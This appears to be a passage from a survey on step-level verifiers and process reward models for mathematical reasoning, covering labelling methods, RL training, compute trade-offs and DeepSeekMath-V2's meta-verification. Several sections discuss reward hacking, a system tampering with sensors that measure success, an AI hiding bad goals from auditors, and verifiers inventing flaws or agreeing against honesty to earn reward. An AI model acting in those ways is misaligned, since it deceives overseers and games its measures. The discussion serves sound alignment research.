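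To test the labels, the researchers marked 788 steps themselves without seeing the model's verdicts. The model's majority verdict matched theirs on 89% of the steps, compared with 76% for a single check. Verifiers trained on majority labels were also better. One that wrote explanations scored 65.7 on ProcessBench, compared with 59.8 when trained on labels from single checks.

Showing the checking model the right answer helped less than voting, and the corresponding verifier scored 63.2. The researchers found that the answer biased the verdicts on individual steps. The model tended to pass flawed steps in solutions whose final answer was right and to reject sound steps in solutions whose final answer was wrong. An answer key can make step labels less accurate, even when a model reads the reasoning.

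Voting reduces random mistakes but reinforces those the model makes consistently. If a model judges a step correctly 70% of the time, the majority of 16 independent checks will be right about 93% of the time. If it judges the step correctly only 30% of the time, perhaps because the error is a common misconception, the majority will be right less than 3% of the time. The vote therefore tends to return the judgement the model makes most often. The 89% agreement suggests that this judgement is usually right on the sampled problems, but the figure may not hold for problems beyond the model's ability.

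The method doesn't depend on a much stronger teacher. The team used a 14-billion-parameter model to check solutions from a model of the same size, then trained a verifier of that size on the results. Voting raised the score of this verifier, which gave verdicts without explanations, from 61.8 to 65.1.

### Learning from rewards

ThinkPRM, GenPRM and the ScalePRM verifiers learned by imitating selected checks. In reinforcement learning (RL), the verifier instead writes its own checks and is rewarded for the good ones. In Xiong and colleagues' version, the verifier reads the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". It gets a reward of 1 if this verdict matches the rollout label and 0 otherwise, regardless of the content of the analysis.

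The algorithm, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. The judge writes four checks of a step, and each gets an advantage

A = (r − μ) / s

where r is its reward, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the four rewards. If three verdicts are right and one is wrong, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right check gets about +0.6 and the wrong one gets −1.7. Training then makes every token in the right checks more likely and every token in the wrong one less likely. The method can therefore strengthen a useful habit, such as recalculating a sum, without anyone having identified it as useful.

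The judge learns nothing when all four verdicts agree, because every advantage is then zero. In Xiong and colleagues' early runs, the judge's checks became so uniform that progress stopped after about 200 rounds of training. The team fixed this by adjusting the algorithm to preserve more variety. If most labels are positive, the judge can also earn rewards by approving nearly everything. Under the any-success rule, about 70% of the labels for the smaller model were positive, so the team discarded the surplus positive ones to leave equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps.

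Xiong and colleagues then removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. The table gives ProcessBench scores for judges trained with the ratio rule:

| Judge | 1.5B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no RL | 24.1 | 35.7 |
| Written reasoning, imitation only | 23.1 | – |
| Classifier with RL | 34.3 | 47.9 |
| Written reasoning with RL | 36.2 | 60.5 |

In the small model, most of the improvement came from RL, which added 10.2 points to the classifier's score, while writing critiques added only 1.9 more. In the larger model, RL added 12.2 points and writing critiques added another 12.6. Xiong and colleagues suggest that writing lets a judge use the reasoning ability it already has, so a stronger model gains more from it. This explanation is plausible, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

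The larger judge was also sensitive to the balance of its training data. When the team left the surplus of positive labels in place, its score fell from 60.5 to 47.9, the same drop as when they removed the writing. The unbalanced judge recognized correct steps well but missed many wrong ones.

Written reasoning without RL didn't help the small model. *ScalePRM* reports a similar result at 14 billion parameters, where a verifier trained to imitate explanations scored 65.7 and one trained to give only verdicts scored 67.5. These results seem to conflict with GenPRM's, in which imitating written analysis added almost 19 points. The most likely explanation is that GenPRM and ThinkPRM started from models already trained to reason at length, while the StepWiser and ScalePRM verifiers started from ordinary instruction-following models. An ordinary model can learn by imitation to write critiques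 that look careful without learning to check carefully, and it then needs RL to learn that skill.

### Rewarding only the final verdict

RL can also train a step verifier without step labels. RL Tango, a 2025 system, trains a verifier together with the model it checks. The verifier is prompted to assess each step and then the final answer, but only its verdict on the answer is supervised. Xiong and colleagues report that it scores 43.9 on ProcessBench, while their best judge of the same size scores 61.9, and conclude that explicit step labels provide a much better training signal.

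*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, complicates that conclusion with a method called TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). The verifier reasons, labels each step, and then labels the whole solution. Its reward is 1 if that last label is right and 0 otherwise. With only 3,200 solutions marked right or wrong, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, from 60.3 to 85.2. Two much larger models, GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus (both since superseded), scored about 79 as prompted judges, and o1-mini scored 87.9.

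The idea behind TIPS is that careful checking of the steps helps a verifier judge the answer. GRPO rewards the whole text of a successful check, so accurate remarks about steps become more likely along with the right final verdict. The paper supports this with an inequality:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(Pₑ) − H(D | Y, R)

Z is the written reasoning, Y is the set of true step labels, D is whether the solution is right, and R is what the model has computed before it writes anything. The left side is how many bits of information the reasoning adds about the step labels. On the right, H(D | R) is how uncertain the outcome is before the reasoning, H_b(Pₑ) is the uncertainty corresponding to the verifier's error rate Pₑ, and H(D | Y, R) is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the step labels were known. Suppose the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the reasoning (1 bit),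 the verifier is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels nearly determine the outcome (0.1 bits left). The reasoning must then add at least 0.43 bits of information about the step labels.

This guarantee does not show that the verifier can locate errors. A wrong solution normally has at least one wrong step, so knowing only that the answer is wrong already gives some information about the step labels. A verifier could therefore satisfy the inequality by solving the problem itself and comparing answers. The evidence that TIPS teaches a model to locate errors is its ProcessBench score.

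The method needs the model to write out its reasoning. Training an instruction-following version of the same model added 13.9 points to its ProcessBench score when it reasoned before labelling, but 0.7 when it output only labels. The label-only outputs hardly varied, so GRPO had almost nothing to compare. Xiong and colleagues' classifiers gained at least 10 points from RL without writing anything, but their reward depended on the step verdict itself. In TIPS, the written reasoning is the only link between the reward and the steps.

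Training a model to judge whole solutions doesn't always make it better at checking steps. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, was trained with TIPS, its accuracy on whole solutions rose quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then declined. The researchers think the model learned to predict whether a solution was wrong without properly checking its steps. A version of the model with prior training in long reasoning improved at both tasks. RL Tango and StepWiser also used Qwen2.5 models. Step labels may have mattered as much as they did in Xiong and colleagues' comparison because those models had not already learned to check step by step.

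### The argument from human approval

So far, the test of a label source has been the accuracy of the verifier it produces. But some researchers value step supervision for its effect on the model being supervised. In 2023, OpenAI argued that rewarding each correct step teaches a model to reason in ways that people endorse. On this view, a reward for the final answer can reinforce any method that reaches that answer, including one that people would reject if they saw it. Rewarding each approved step makes that less likely, and should also make the reasoning easier to follow.

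Safer methods often make a system less capable, and this loss, known as an alignment tax, discourages developers from using them. OpenAI said step supervision had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", because it had produced the better reward model as well as a safety benefit. OpenAI did not know how far the result would generalize.

In 2022, Ought, the research organization that created the AI research assistant Elicit, had made a broader case for building AI systems out of steps that people understand and supervise directly, rather than training them on final results. People trust a space telescope before launch because engineers can explain why each part should work, not because they have watched many similar telescopes succeed. Ought argued that AI should earn trust in the same way for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy, where results arrive too late to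 train on. It also argued that a system trained on results will eventually learn to game the measure of success, for example by tampering with the sensors that record it, and that avoiding such training leaves no such measure to game.

Ought also saw why developers might abandon this approach. Training the whole system on the final result will almost always improve that result, but it can change what the parts do. Ought's example was MuZero, a game-playing program with a component that looks like a model of the world. Because all the components are trained together to win games, this one need not represent the world in a way a person would recognize. The decline of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct under TIPS is a small example of the same problem. The model kept printing a label for every step, but the labels became less reliable as training on the outcome continued.

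In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes (2023) tried to work out what this kind of training must exclude to be safer. The essay analyses a version proposed by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. Suppose an AI thinks for five hours, out of sight and with no access to the outside world, and then proposes to send an email. In training on results, the email goes out and the AI gets a reward if it works. If the email worked by deceiving someone, training has reinforced deception. In Karnofsky's version, an auditor sometimes stops the AI before the email goes out and judges whether sending it is a good idea. That judgment is the only training signal, and it affects only the thinking that led to this proposal. The essential rule is that no training signal may depend on the consequences of actions in the real world.

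Byrnes accepts that this would prevent one kind of failure, in which training gradually reinforces harmful actions that nobody noticed. It would not stop an AI that had acquired bad goals in some other way and hid them until it could act on them. It would also train the AI to make proposals look better to auditors than they are. And the restriction could severely limit what the AI can do, perhaps so much that it could do nothing important. Byrnes was thinking of future systems that learn more like a human brain than like a language model, and warns that the conclusions may not apply to language models.

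Another of Byrnes's objections does apply directly to written reasoning. Each step an AI writes is itself the result of thinking that nobody sees, although supporters of step supervision present the method as a way to see how an AI works. For that reason, Byrnes thought it was "almost a shell game" to call the method "process-based". Someone who approves a step is approving its text, not the thinking that produced it. The same is true of a verifier's critique, and the problem is worse when the reward depends only on the verdict, because then nobody has approved even the critique's text.

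### Success without approval

The argument from human approval fits PRM800K well. People read and marked its steps, so a verifier trained on their labels passes on their judgment, with some errors, to any model trained on its rewards. A rollout label records only the success of rollouts from a step, and it can be produced without anyone reading the step.

Labels based on completions can differ from a person's judgement. If a model writes down the correct answer halfway through a hard problem without giving a reason, most completions from that point will repeat it. The success rate then jumps to nearly 100%, and every rule in the table above would label the step correct, but a person would want to know where the answer came from. Conversely, a person might approve of a careful division into cases even if the model then tends to make mistakes working through them, while a ratio rule would mark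 that step incorrect.

Rollout labels are therefore a form of outcome supervision, applied one step at a time, so OpenAI's claim about endorsed reasoning doesn't automatically extend to them. Whether they break the rule that Byrnes describes depends on the task. In mathematics, finishing a solution only produces more text and changes nothing in the outside world. For an AI that sends emails or moves money, measuring how often a step leads to success would mean carrying it out, at least in simulation, and training on the consequences.

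A verifier can agree with people without having learned from their labels. Human annotators marked the errors in ProcessBench, so its score measures agreement with human judgment about steps. ThinkPRM, whose training data was filtered using human labels, scored 59.1. GenPRM, trained with rollout labels and a model's judgments, scored 75.2, and the best TIPS verifier, trained without step labels, scored 85.2. Differences between the underlying models account for some of this, but human labels are not necessary for close agreement. A human labeler may also approve a false step because it sounds convincing. Rollout labels avoid this weakness because they depend on whether the final answer matches the answer key.

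This is a good reply for mathematics, where experts can mark the errors and confirm the agreement. It is much less reassuring for the forecasting and policy questions that motivated Ought. Those questions have no answer key for computing rollout labels, and people may not be able to mark errors reliably enough to test a verifier. High agreement on existing solutions also doesn't show that a verifier will stay accurate once a model trains against it, which a later section covers.

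Results are weaker outside mathematics. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* also reports tests on AI agents that search for information and use software tools. TIPS improved three models' average accuracy at finding the first bad step by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points, but even the best of them found it only 49.1% of the time. The researchers attribute the weaker results to a looser connection between steps and outcomes. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, and then there may be no clearly wrong step to link to the outcome.

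## What written checks add to accuracy, and at what cost

A verifier that finds more errors should help a model give more right answers, but accuracy usually improves much less than error detection does. Written checks also take far more compute than a classifier's scores. Whether they are worth using depends on how the developer uses them and on how well self-consistency would do with the same compute.

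### Ranking, searching and rechecking

The simplest use is reranking, which uses the verifier's scores to choose among finished solutions. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, while weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer and picks the answer with the largest total. Suppose five of ten solutions give the answer 12 and score 0.3 each, four give 15 and score 0.7 each, and one gives 20 and scores 0.95. Self-consistency picks 12, the most common answer, and best-of-N picks 20. Weighted voting picks 15, whose total of 2.8 beats 1.5 for 12 and 0.95 for 20. Weighted voting protects against a single wrong solution with an undeserved high score, and Khalifa and colleagues used it for most of their best-of-N tests of ThinkPRM.

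A verifier can also compare solutions two at a time, which may help when the scores given to each solution separately cluster near 0 and 1. *V₁* (2026) tests this with models that judge their own solutions, using one to three comparisons per solution.

In guided search, the verifier intervenes before the solutions are finished. The usual method is beam search. The model writes several candidates for the next step, the verifier scores them, and the search continues from the best few. This abandons bad paths early but calls the verifier very often. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, studied how often it needs to be called. Their search lets the model write g steps between checks, so g = 1 is ordinary beam search, and checking only at the end is best-of-N. If the search keeps B₁ partial solutions, tries B₂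 continuations of each, and needs L steps to finish, then

number of checks = B₁ × B₂ × L / g

With B₁ = B₂ = 4 and L = 12, the search makes 192 checks at g = 1 and 64 at g = 3. The model also writes fewer steps at g = 3, 96 instead of 192, because the search extends only the surviving partial solutions before it branches again.

The best interval between checks depended on the model solving the problems. With a strong mathematics model, checking every third step gave about 88% on MATH-500, a set of 500 MATH problems. Checking every step took four times the compute and did slightly worse. A weaker general-purpose model did best with a check at every step. Chen and colleagues also found that more than half of the score changes across two steps were below 1% of the score range, so many of the checks gave the search almost no new information. Their verifiers were classifiers. A written check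 takes much more compute per call, so checking less often would probably save even more.

Another kind of search works on a single solution. In Xiong and colleagues' version, the model writes one step and the judge accepts or rejects it. The software deletes a rejected step and the model tries again, up to five times.

A verifier can also use more compute for checking, either by averaging over parallel critiques, as GenRM does, or by extending one critique after a prompt such as "Let's verify again". Khalifa and colleagues found the two methods about equally good at equal token budgets, though parallel critiques were sometimes slightly better. On 200 Olympiad-level solutions, the prompted judge got worse once its check passed 16,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM made better use of the extra length and beat a classifier by 15 points.

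The benefit of parallel critiques varied. With four critiques instead of one, the smallest ThinkPRM raised accuracy in guided search on MATH problems by more than 5 points. But when Xiong and colleagues took a majority vote over eight checks of each step, their 7-billion-parameter judges gained only 1.3 to 2.2 points on ProcessBench. They suggest that voting helps less with checks than with answers to mathematics problems because a check has only two possible verdicts, while wrong answers tend to scatter over many values.

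### From finding errors to right answers

Xiong and colleagues tested their reject-and-regenerate search on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. Without a judge, the model solved 73.3% of the problems. With a classifier as the judge, it solved up to 76.9%, and with written checks, up to 79.0%. The table lists these results with the judges' ProcessBench scores for each of the three rules for turning rollouts into training labels.

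| Judge | Labelling rule | ProcessBench score | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 73.3 |
| Classifier | Any success | 38.9 | 74.8 |
| Written checks | Any success | 53.8 | 77.5 |
| Classifier | Ratio | 35.7 | 76.7 |
| Written checks | Ratio | 60.5 | 79.0 |
| Classifier | Best-of-4 | 39.7 | 76.9 |
| Written checks | Best-of-4 | 61.9 | 78.3 |

Judges that write checks lead classifiers by much more in locating errors on ProcessBench than in final answers. The two leads are 22 and 1.4 points under the best-of-4 rule, 25 and 2.3 under the ratio rule, and 15 and 2.7 under the any-success rule. The smallest lead in locating errors thus goes with the largest lead in final answers. Even the small leads in final answers may not come entirely from the writing, because the judges were trained with reinforcement learning and the classifiers were not.

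One reason for the shrinkage is that the model already solved most of the problems, so only the 26.7% it got wrong left room for improvement. Under the ratio rule, written checks recovered a net 5.7 points, about a fifth of the failures, and the classifier recovered 3.4 points, about an eighth.

Another reason is that rejecting a bad step doesn't supply a good one. The judge's critique may explain exactly what was wrong, but the search uses only the word "Negative" and doesn't pass the critique to the model. The model gets more attempts, but if it misunderstands the problem, it may well make the same mistake five times.

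The two tests also penalize mistakes differently. On ProcessBench, wrongly rejecting one step of a flawless solution counts as failing the whole solution. In the search, it only leads to another attempt, which will often be fine. Missing an error also matters less in the search if the model later notices and corrects it. Problem difficulty explains little of the difference, because written checks led by 20 points even on the part of ProcessBench that uses MATH problems.

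Under the ratio rule, the search with written checks kept an average of 653 tokens per problem and deleted 295, while the search with the classifier deleted 220. These figures exclude the text the judge wrote. Solutions had about seven steps, so even a 100-token critique of each step would add about as much text as the solution itself. Xiong and colleagues compared the search to a single unguided solution, not to self-consistency with the same amount of compute, so their results don't show that checking was the best use of that compute.

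### Results outside mathematics

The case for written checks may be stronger on subjects the verifier wasn't trained on. Khalifa and colleagues trained ThinkPRM only on mathematics, then used it to choose answers to graduate-level multiple-choice physics questions from GPQA Diamond and programs for coding problems from LiveCodeBench. ThinkPRM beat a classifier trained on all of PRM800K by 8 points in physics and 4.5 points in coding.

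The tests had only 86 physics questions and 200 coding problems, so the leads amount to about seven questions and nine programs. At around 60% accuracy, the standard error on 86 questions is about 5 points, although comparing two verifiers on the same questions removes some of that noise. The physics lead appeared with 32 solutions to choose from, where the classifier's accuracy had dropped sharply. A second classifier, trained on much more data, also did poorly on the coding problems.

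Written checks plausibly transfer better to other subjects. A classifier trained on mathematics may learn features of faulty mathematical text that are of little use elsewhere, while a model that writes critiques can draw on what it already knows about physics or programming. But the results don't test this explanation directly.

ThinkPRM's results in mathematics also come from small samples. In guided search on 100 MATH problems, its smallest version beat the classifier by about 5 points, or five problems. The larger version's advantage in reranking came mostly from the harder problems. None of these comparisons gave the two methods equal compute. ThinkPRM typically wrote 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check, while the classifier made a single pass.

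### Counting the cost of checking

To compare methods fairly, Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, counted the compute for solutions and checks together. A language model with P parameters does roughly 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If it writes S solutions of T_S tokens and checks each one V times in T_V tokens, the total is

2P (T_S × S + T_V × S × V)

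Dividing by the cost of one solution gives a simpler measure:

C = S (1 + λV), where λ = T_V / T_S

If a check is as long as a solution, λ is 1, and generating 32 solutions and checking each one eight times takes 32 × (1 + 8) = 288 units of compute, enough to generate 288 unchecked solutions. The trained verifiers in the study could write twice as much per check as the model wrote per solution, so λ was 2, and the same procedure would take as much compute as 544 unchecked solutions.

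This reverses a common conclusion. On MATH problems, a trained verifier that checked each solution 32 times matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. When Singhi and colleagues included the cost of the checks, it needed eight times as much compute to match self-consistency. They found the same pattern with other models and problems:

| Model and problems | Verifier | Compute needed to match self-consistency | Largest reported gain | Compute for that gain |
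|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | trained | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | trained | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | trained | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA Diamond | prompted | – | 2.5% | 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is a competition for strong high-school students. Some of these gains amount to very few questions. The GPQA test used 64 questions, so a 2.5% gain is fewer than two. The verifiers critiqued the steps of each solution, then gave one verdict on the whole solution. A verifier that writes a separate check for every step could take more compute.

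Self-consistency does well on small compute budgets because the first few extra solutions help a lot. In the MATH experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy levelled off at around 128 solutions, and checking became worthwhile only when more sampling no longer helped. Even then, the best use of a larger compute budget, C, was to increase both, with the number of solutions growing as C to the power 0.57 and the number of checks per solution as C to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

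A classifier avoids most of this computation. In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier with 1.5 billion parameters to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter verifier that writes out its checks. With 32 solutions to each AIME 2025 problem, using the classifier alone to pick the highest-scoring solution (best-of-N) reached 60.8% accuracy, below the 66.6% for self-consistency, which picks the most common answer. Weighting each solution's vote by its classifier score raised accuracy to 68.8%.

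A slightly different rule reached 69.1%. It scores each answer a as

average verifier score − α ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of solutions, n is the number that gave answer a, and α is 0.5. With 32 solutions, an answer that appears once loses 0.87 and an answer that appears 15 times loses 0.11. A rare answer can still win, but only with a much better score. Montgomery and colleagues applied this rule to Heimdall's scores too, so the written checks also had the benefit of the vote.

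Scoring 32 solutions with the classifier took 2% as much computation as writing them, while checking each one once with Heimdall took about 155% as much. The difference in time was larger because the classifier reads a whole solution at once, while Heimdall writes its check token by token. On one H100 graphics processor, the model took about 24 minutes to write 32 solutions, and the classifier scored them in 1.7 seconds. Heimdall took 57 minutes to check each of them twice. In about 24 minutes, a developer could get either 32 solutions with classifier scores or 8 solutions with two written checks each.

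On AIME 2025, written checks and the classifier combined with voting were equally accurate at about 22.5 minutes per problem. With less time, the classifier combined with voting was always better, leading by 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes and 2.8 points at 15.7 minutes. The 15.3-point lead is weak evidence about the quality of written checks, because 13.8 minutes was only enough to write and check one or two solutions, which left Heimdall almost nothing to choose from. With more time, extra solutions helped less and written checks became more accurate than the classifier with voting. The point at which the two are equal would change with a different model, verifier or set of problems.

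### When written checks win

Voting fails when the right answer is not the most common one. If a model gets a hard problem right in 10% of attempts but gives one particular wrong answer in 20%, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick that wrong answer. But 32 samples have a 97% chance of including at least one right solution, and a good verifier can find it.

The results fit this account. Singhi and colleagues found that the verifier gave a relative improvement over self-consistency of up to 30% on the hardest MATH problems and nearly doubled the success rate on AIME 2024. Both comparisons were made at budgets where additional votes would have added little accuracy. The verifier still has to reject the common wrong answer nearly every time, and a later section covers how false acceptances limit the method.

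Better verifiers also make checking worthwhile at smaller compute budgets. Llama-3.1-8B trained to verify matched the prompted version with up to 16 times less compute. Current reasoning models check solutions better, so the break-even points from 2025 may be too high for them. But these models also solve more problems in a single attempt, so a verifier can add less accuracy.

Two comparisons from 2026 suggest that verifiers still struggle to show an advantage on equal budgets. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to give one with a vote that answers only when enough solutions agree. On 100 GPQA questions, a vote among eight solutions, which used about as many output tokens as the verifier, answered 35 questions and got 29 right (83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 92%). When the two methods answered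 about the same share of questions, the data could not show that either was better, or that they were equally good.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) tested methods in which a model criticizes its own work and then tries again. These methods make more use of a critique's content than reranking does, because the critique goes back to the model that solves the problem. Even so, two well-known ones, Self-Refine and Reflexion, performed worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens when tested on small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters).

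A stronger model can gain more from revision. One search revises ten solutions over five rounds. It uses scores from the prompted auditor described earlier, which writes at most twelve words about each step, to choose which solutions to copy and which revisions to keep. With gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the search solved 90.0% of AIME 2025 problems, compared with 76.7% for a vote among the original ten solutions. The search used nearly eight times as much compute as the vote.

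Most of that gain seems to come from the revising. Using the auditor's scores only to weight the vote among the original solutions gave an accuracy of 77.8%. A rival method with no verifier, which repeatedly asks the model to combine several solutions into a new one, reached 87.8% at about 60% of the cost. On a second competition, the rival led 77.8% to 75.4%. The auditor did better on graduate-level science questions, 71.4% to 68.6%, but differences this small are close to the variation between runs.

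### Checking before training instead

A developer can also run the written checks once, while preparing training data, so that they add no computation when the trained model answers questions. Xiong and colleagues had their judge choose among correct solutions by their average step score, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on its choices. Average accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems rose from 60.1% to 63.0%. Training on solutions chosen only for having the right answer gave 60.9%, and using a classifier to choose gave up to 61.9%, about one point less than using the judge's written checks.

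*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) went further by using no answer key. A model wrote eight solutions to each of about 53,000 mathematics questions and checked them in three ways. First it guessed the question from the solution and compared its guess with the real question. Then it checked the facts and logic, and finally whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times, and a solution entered the training data only if it passed every time.

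They compared this with running the same checks whenever the model answers a question. The first check takes two calls to the model and the others take one each, so checking at answer time requires up to 8 + 8 × 4 × 5 = 168 calls per problem. The trained model needs one. The table gives accuracy on two competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT 2025:

| Model | Original (1 call) | After training (1 call) | Checks at answer time (up to 168 calls) |
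|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 9.7 / 6.7 | 12.7 / 10.0 | 10.7 / 9.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.3 / 39.3 | 69.3 / 46.0 | 68.0 / 45.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.0 / 42.3 | 64.7 / 48.7 | 67.7 / 47.0 |

The trained model did better in five of the six comparisons, although most of the differences are small. The computation moves to data preparation, which could take up to 8.9 million calls. Leaving aside the training itself, the method saves as many calls as the preparation used after about 53,000 problems, the same as the number of training questions, and a popular model answers far more than that. Lee and Liang did not include a vote among 168 solutions in this comparison, so the comparison doesn't show that the checks were the best use of compute at answer time.

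The quality of the checks affected accuracy. In coding, training the 4-billion-parameter model on its own unfiltered solutions made it worse, while training on filtered ones improved it. In mathematics, a simpler filter that checked only whether each solution was correct raised accuracy by an average of 4.9 points, compared with 8.4 points for the three-part check. The model trains only on the solutions that pass, not on the written checks. Lee and Liang warn that this training can reinforce a model's systematic mistakes, since a model that consistently accepts a certain error will also train on it.

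## Checking proofs that have no answer key

Every attempt to prove that √2 is irrational ends with the same conclusion, whether or not the argument is valid. Answer keys, self-consistency and rollout labels all depend on the final answer, so they can't separate valid proofs from invalid ones. The verifier has to judge the argument itself, and its verdict depends entirely on its critique.

Training on final answers doesn't prepare models well to write or check proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (November 2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues observed that models trained this way still write invalid proofs and often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws. The paper describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model to write and check proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

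### Rewarding the right score

The team collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write and refine candidate proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. The experts scored whole proofs and did not have to label each step.

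The verifier reads a problem and a proof, summarizes any issues it finds, and gives one of the same three scores. It learns by reinforcement learning, with the reward

R = R_format × R_score, where R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

Here s is the expert's score, s′ is the verifier's, and R_format is 1 if the output contains both a summary and a score. If the expert gave 0.5, the reward is 1 when the verifier also gives 0.5, and 0.5 when it gives 0 or 1. If the expert gave 0 and the verifier gives 1, the reward is 0.

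This reward has a loophole because it doesn't depend on which issues the verifier reports. Suppose a proof by induction has a sound base case but an inductive step that fails when n is 2, and the expert scores it 0. A verifier that reports a missing base case and scores the proof 0 gets the full reward, although the flaw it reports doesn't exist and it missed the real one. The reward for Xiong and colleagues' judges had the same loophole.

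### Checking the critique

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, which checks whether the issues named in a critique exist and whether they justify its score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's critiques on this basis, again with 0, 0.5 or 1, and the team trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict their ratings. Its rating then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

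R = R_format × R_score × R_meta

In the induction example, a verifier that gives the right score but invents a flaw now earns 1 × 1 × 0 = 0. Because the factors multiply, an accurate score can't make up for a false critique.

On proofs held out from training, the meta-verifier's average quality rating for the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same.

This result shows unusually clearly that a verifier can become more useful for oversight without scoring proofs more accurately. A developer who uses only the scores, to rank proofs or to reward a model, gains nothing from the change, but a person who reads the critiques to learn what is wrong with a proof should find fewer invented flaws.

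However, the meta-verifier both rated the critiques and supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may come from critiques that score higher without being more accurate. A blind comparison by experts would be better evidence. The team also didn't test whether the critiques helped anyone review a proof.

Better critiques can also improve accuracy if a model uses them to revise its work, as DeepSeek's system does. The quality of that system's critiques therefore matters even if no person reads them.

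### A reward for admitting failure

The team next used the verifier's scores to train a proof generator. When they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore trained it to follow each proof with a self-analysis in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

R = R_format × (0.76 R_Y + 0.24 R_Z), where R_Z = (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta

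R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof, written as s in the second formula. The generator gives its own proof the score s′, and R_meta is the meta-verification rating of the generator's self-analysis. The table shows the reward when the format is right and R_meta is 1.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
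| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |

A failed proof scores 0.24 if the generator's self-analysis labels it as failed, and 0 if the self-analysis labels it as correct. A correct proof scores much higher, so the best strategy is to find and fix flaws before giving the final response.

The last row shows that the formula rewards the generator for agreeing with the verifier, even when honesty requires disagreeing. The score s comes from the verifier, not from a mathematician, so it can be wrong. Suppose the generator finds a flaw in its proof that the verifier misses, and the verifier scores the proof 1. The generator then earns 1.00 for calling the proof perfect and at most 0.88 for reporting the flaw and giving the proof a lower score.

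### Labels without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed more time to label its proofs. The team first sped up their work by showing them several of the verifier's critiques of each proof, then automated the labelling:

1. The verifier writes n critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier assesses each critique that reports an issue m times. The critique counts as valid if most of the assessments confirm it.
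3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are valid, the proof gets that score as its label. If no critique reports a valid issue, the label is 1. In all other cases, the team discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Suppose n is 16 and k is 2. If three critiques score the proof 0 and the meta-verifier confirms two of them, the label is 0. If it confirms only one, the proof gets no automatic label.

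The method depends on two observations. First, repeated checks are more likely to catch a flaw than a single check. If each of the sixteen critiques has an independent 20% chance of finding the flaw, there is an 86% chance that at least two will find it. Second, confirming a flaw that a critique has named is easier than finding one. Researchers call this kind of advantage a generation-verification gap, the amount by which a model is better at checking work (here, a critique) than at producing it.

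In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the experts entirely. Shao and colleagues report that, in quality checks, these labels agreed well with expert judgement. But if every critique misses a flaw, the proof gets a label of 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw. The majority votes in *ScalePRM* had the same weakness.

### The 64-check search

For the hardest problems, the trained model writes the proofs and checks them. It starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each. In each round, the software takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferring critiques that report issues. The model writes a revised proof from every pair, and the new proofs join the pool. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

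This takes a lot of compute. The first pool alone needs 4,096 critiques. Each round then adds 64 × 8 = 512 proofs, and checking each proof 64 times takes almost 33,000 more critiques.

Experts graded the system's best proof of each problem. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both results reached the gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. The results were impressive in November 2025, though models proved much harder theorems in 2026.

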